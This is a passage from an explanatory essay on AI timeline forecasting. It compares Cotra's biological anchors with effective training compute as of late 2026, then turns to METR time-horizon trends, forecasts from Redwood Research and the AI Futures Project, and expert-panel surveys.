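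The anchors are amounts of training computation with 2020 methods, so they should be compared with effective computation. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 in mid-2020 multiplies effective computation by about five million over six and a half years. By that measure, the largest training runs of late 2026 are equivalent to about 1.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Compared with late 2026 | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
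|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Passed, by a factor of 150 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 70 times more | 2028 |
| Genome | 700 times more | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 20,000 times more | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 7 million times more | 2033 |
| Evolution | 70 billion times more | 2037 |

AI models have passed only the lifetime anchor, and the models of 2024 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is evidence that the lifetime anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of 5%. The later dates depend on growth that may not last. To reach the evolution anchor in 2037, developers would have to use hundreds of thousands of times more computation than in 2026, even if algorithms kept improving threefold every year.

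Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model trains on. Astral Codex Ten mistakes it for the length of the tasks a model can do, and so argues that present models have also ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because they can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But a model trained on short examples may be able to do long tasks, as in Karnofsky's essay example. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next token can now work for hours on a program. If anything, that supports short horizons, though developers have also trained these models on longer tasks with reinforcement learning.

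### Forecasts from measured performance

A forecaster can also measure what models do and extend the trend, without relying on comparisons with the brain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long human experts take to complete tasks in software and machine learning. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time and calls this the model's time horizon.

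Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses this trend to make a forecast. If time horizons double every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or 2029. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, a nearly 400-fold increase, which is enough to go from 25 minutes to a working month. The calculation doesn't involve the brain, but the forecaster still has to choose an end point by judgement. Redwood Research chose a month because automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially.

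Such forecasts have recently tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions about AI progress during the year. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's results for new models.

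METR has since found signs that the pace is increasing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. If time horizons also doubled twice as fast, Redwood Research's four years would become two. But the estimate covers only tasks with a clear definition of success, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

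Expert panels give much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens during the century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047.

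The assumption makes these dates earlier. If someone gives the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century, and their median date assuming it does is 2050, they give it only a 40% chance of happening by 2050.

The gap of about 20 years between 2028 and the panel's medians is partly due to their different milestones. Kokotajlo's milestone covers one occupation, in which success is fairly easy to test. The panel's covers every lawyer, manager and therapist, so a single difficult occupation is enough to delay it. The rest of the gap depends on what happens after AI automates programming. The two milestones should be only a few years apart if automated research quickly solves the remaining problems, but they could be decades apart if progress on work without clear tests stays slow. METR's measurements on well-specified tasks can't show which is more likely.

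The experts' median is the same year as Cotra's 2020 median, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support her method. The two forecasts define the milestone differently, the panel's dates are conditional on it happening this century, and Cotra had moved to an earlier date four years before the poll.

### The weight that forecasters still give to brain size

Brain size now has very little direct influence on the best-known forecasts. Like Cotra's model, the AI Futures Project's original model estimates how much effective computation a milestone requires, but it bases the estimate on METR's time horizons, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an overview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, presents seven pieces of evidence, none of them about the brain. They include AI companies' revenue, METR's graph and a breakthrough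 in mathematics.

Cotra's practice has changed in the same way. Planned Obsolescence lists her predictions about 2025, which cover five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public attention to AI. These questions can be answered within a year, unlike the uncheckable claim that the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

The anchors made more sense in 2020, when language models could do little useful work and there was no trend in the length of tasks they could complete to extrapolate from. They could show someone who assumed general AI was centuries away that a brain-sized training run might be affordable within a few decades. Karnofsky defended them mainly for this purpose, and said they gave people who already expected AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. In 2026 those people can cite measured performance, which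 is more direct evidence than any synapse count.
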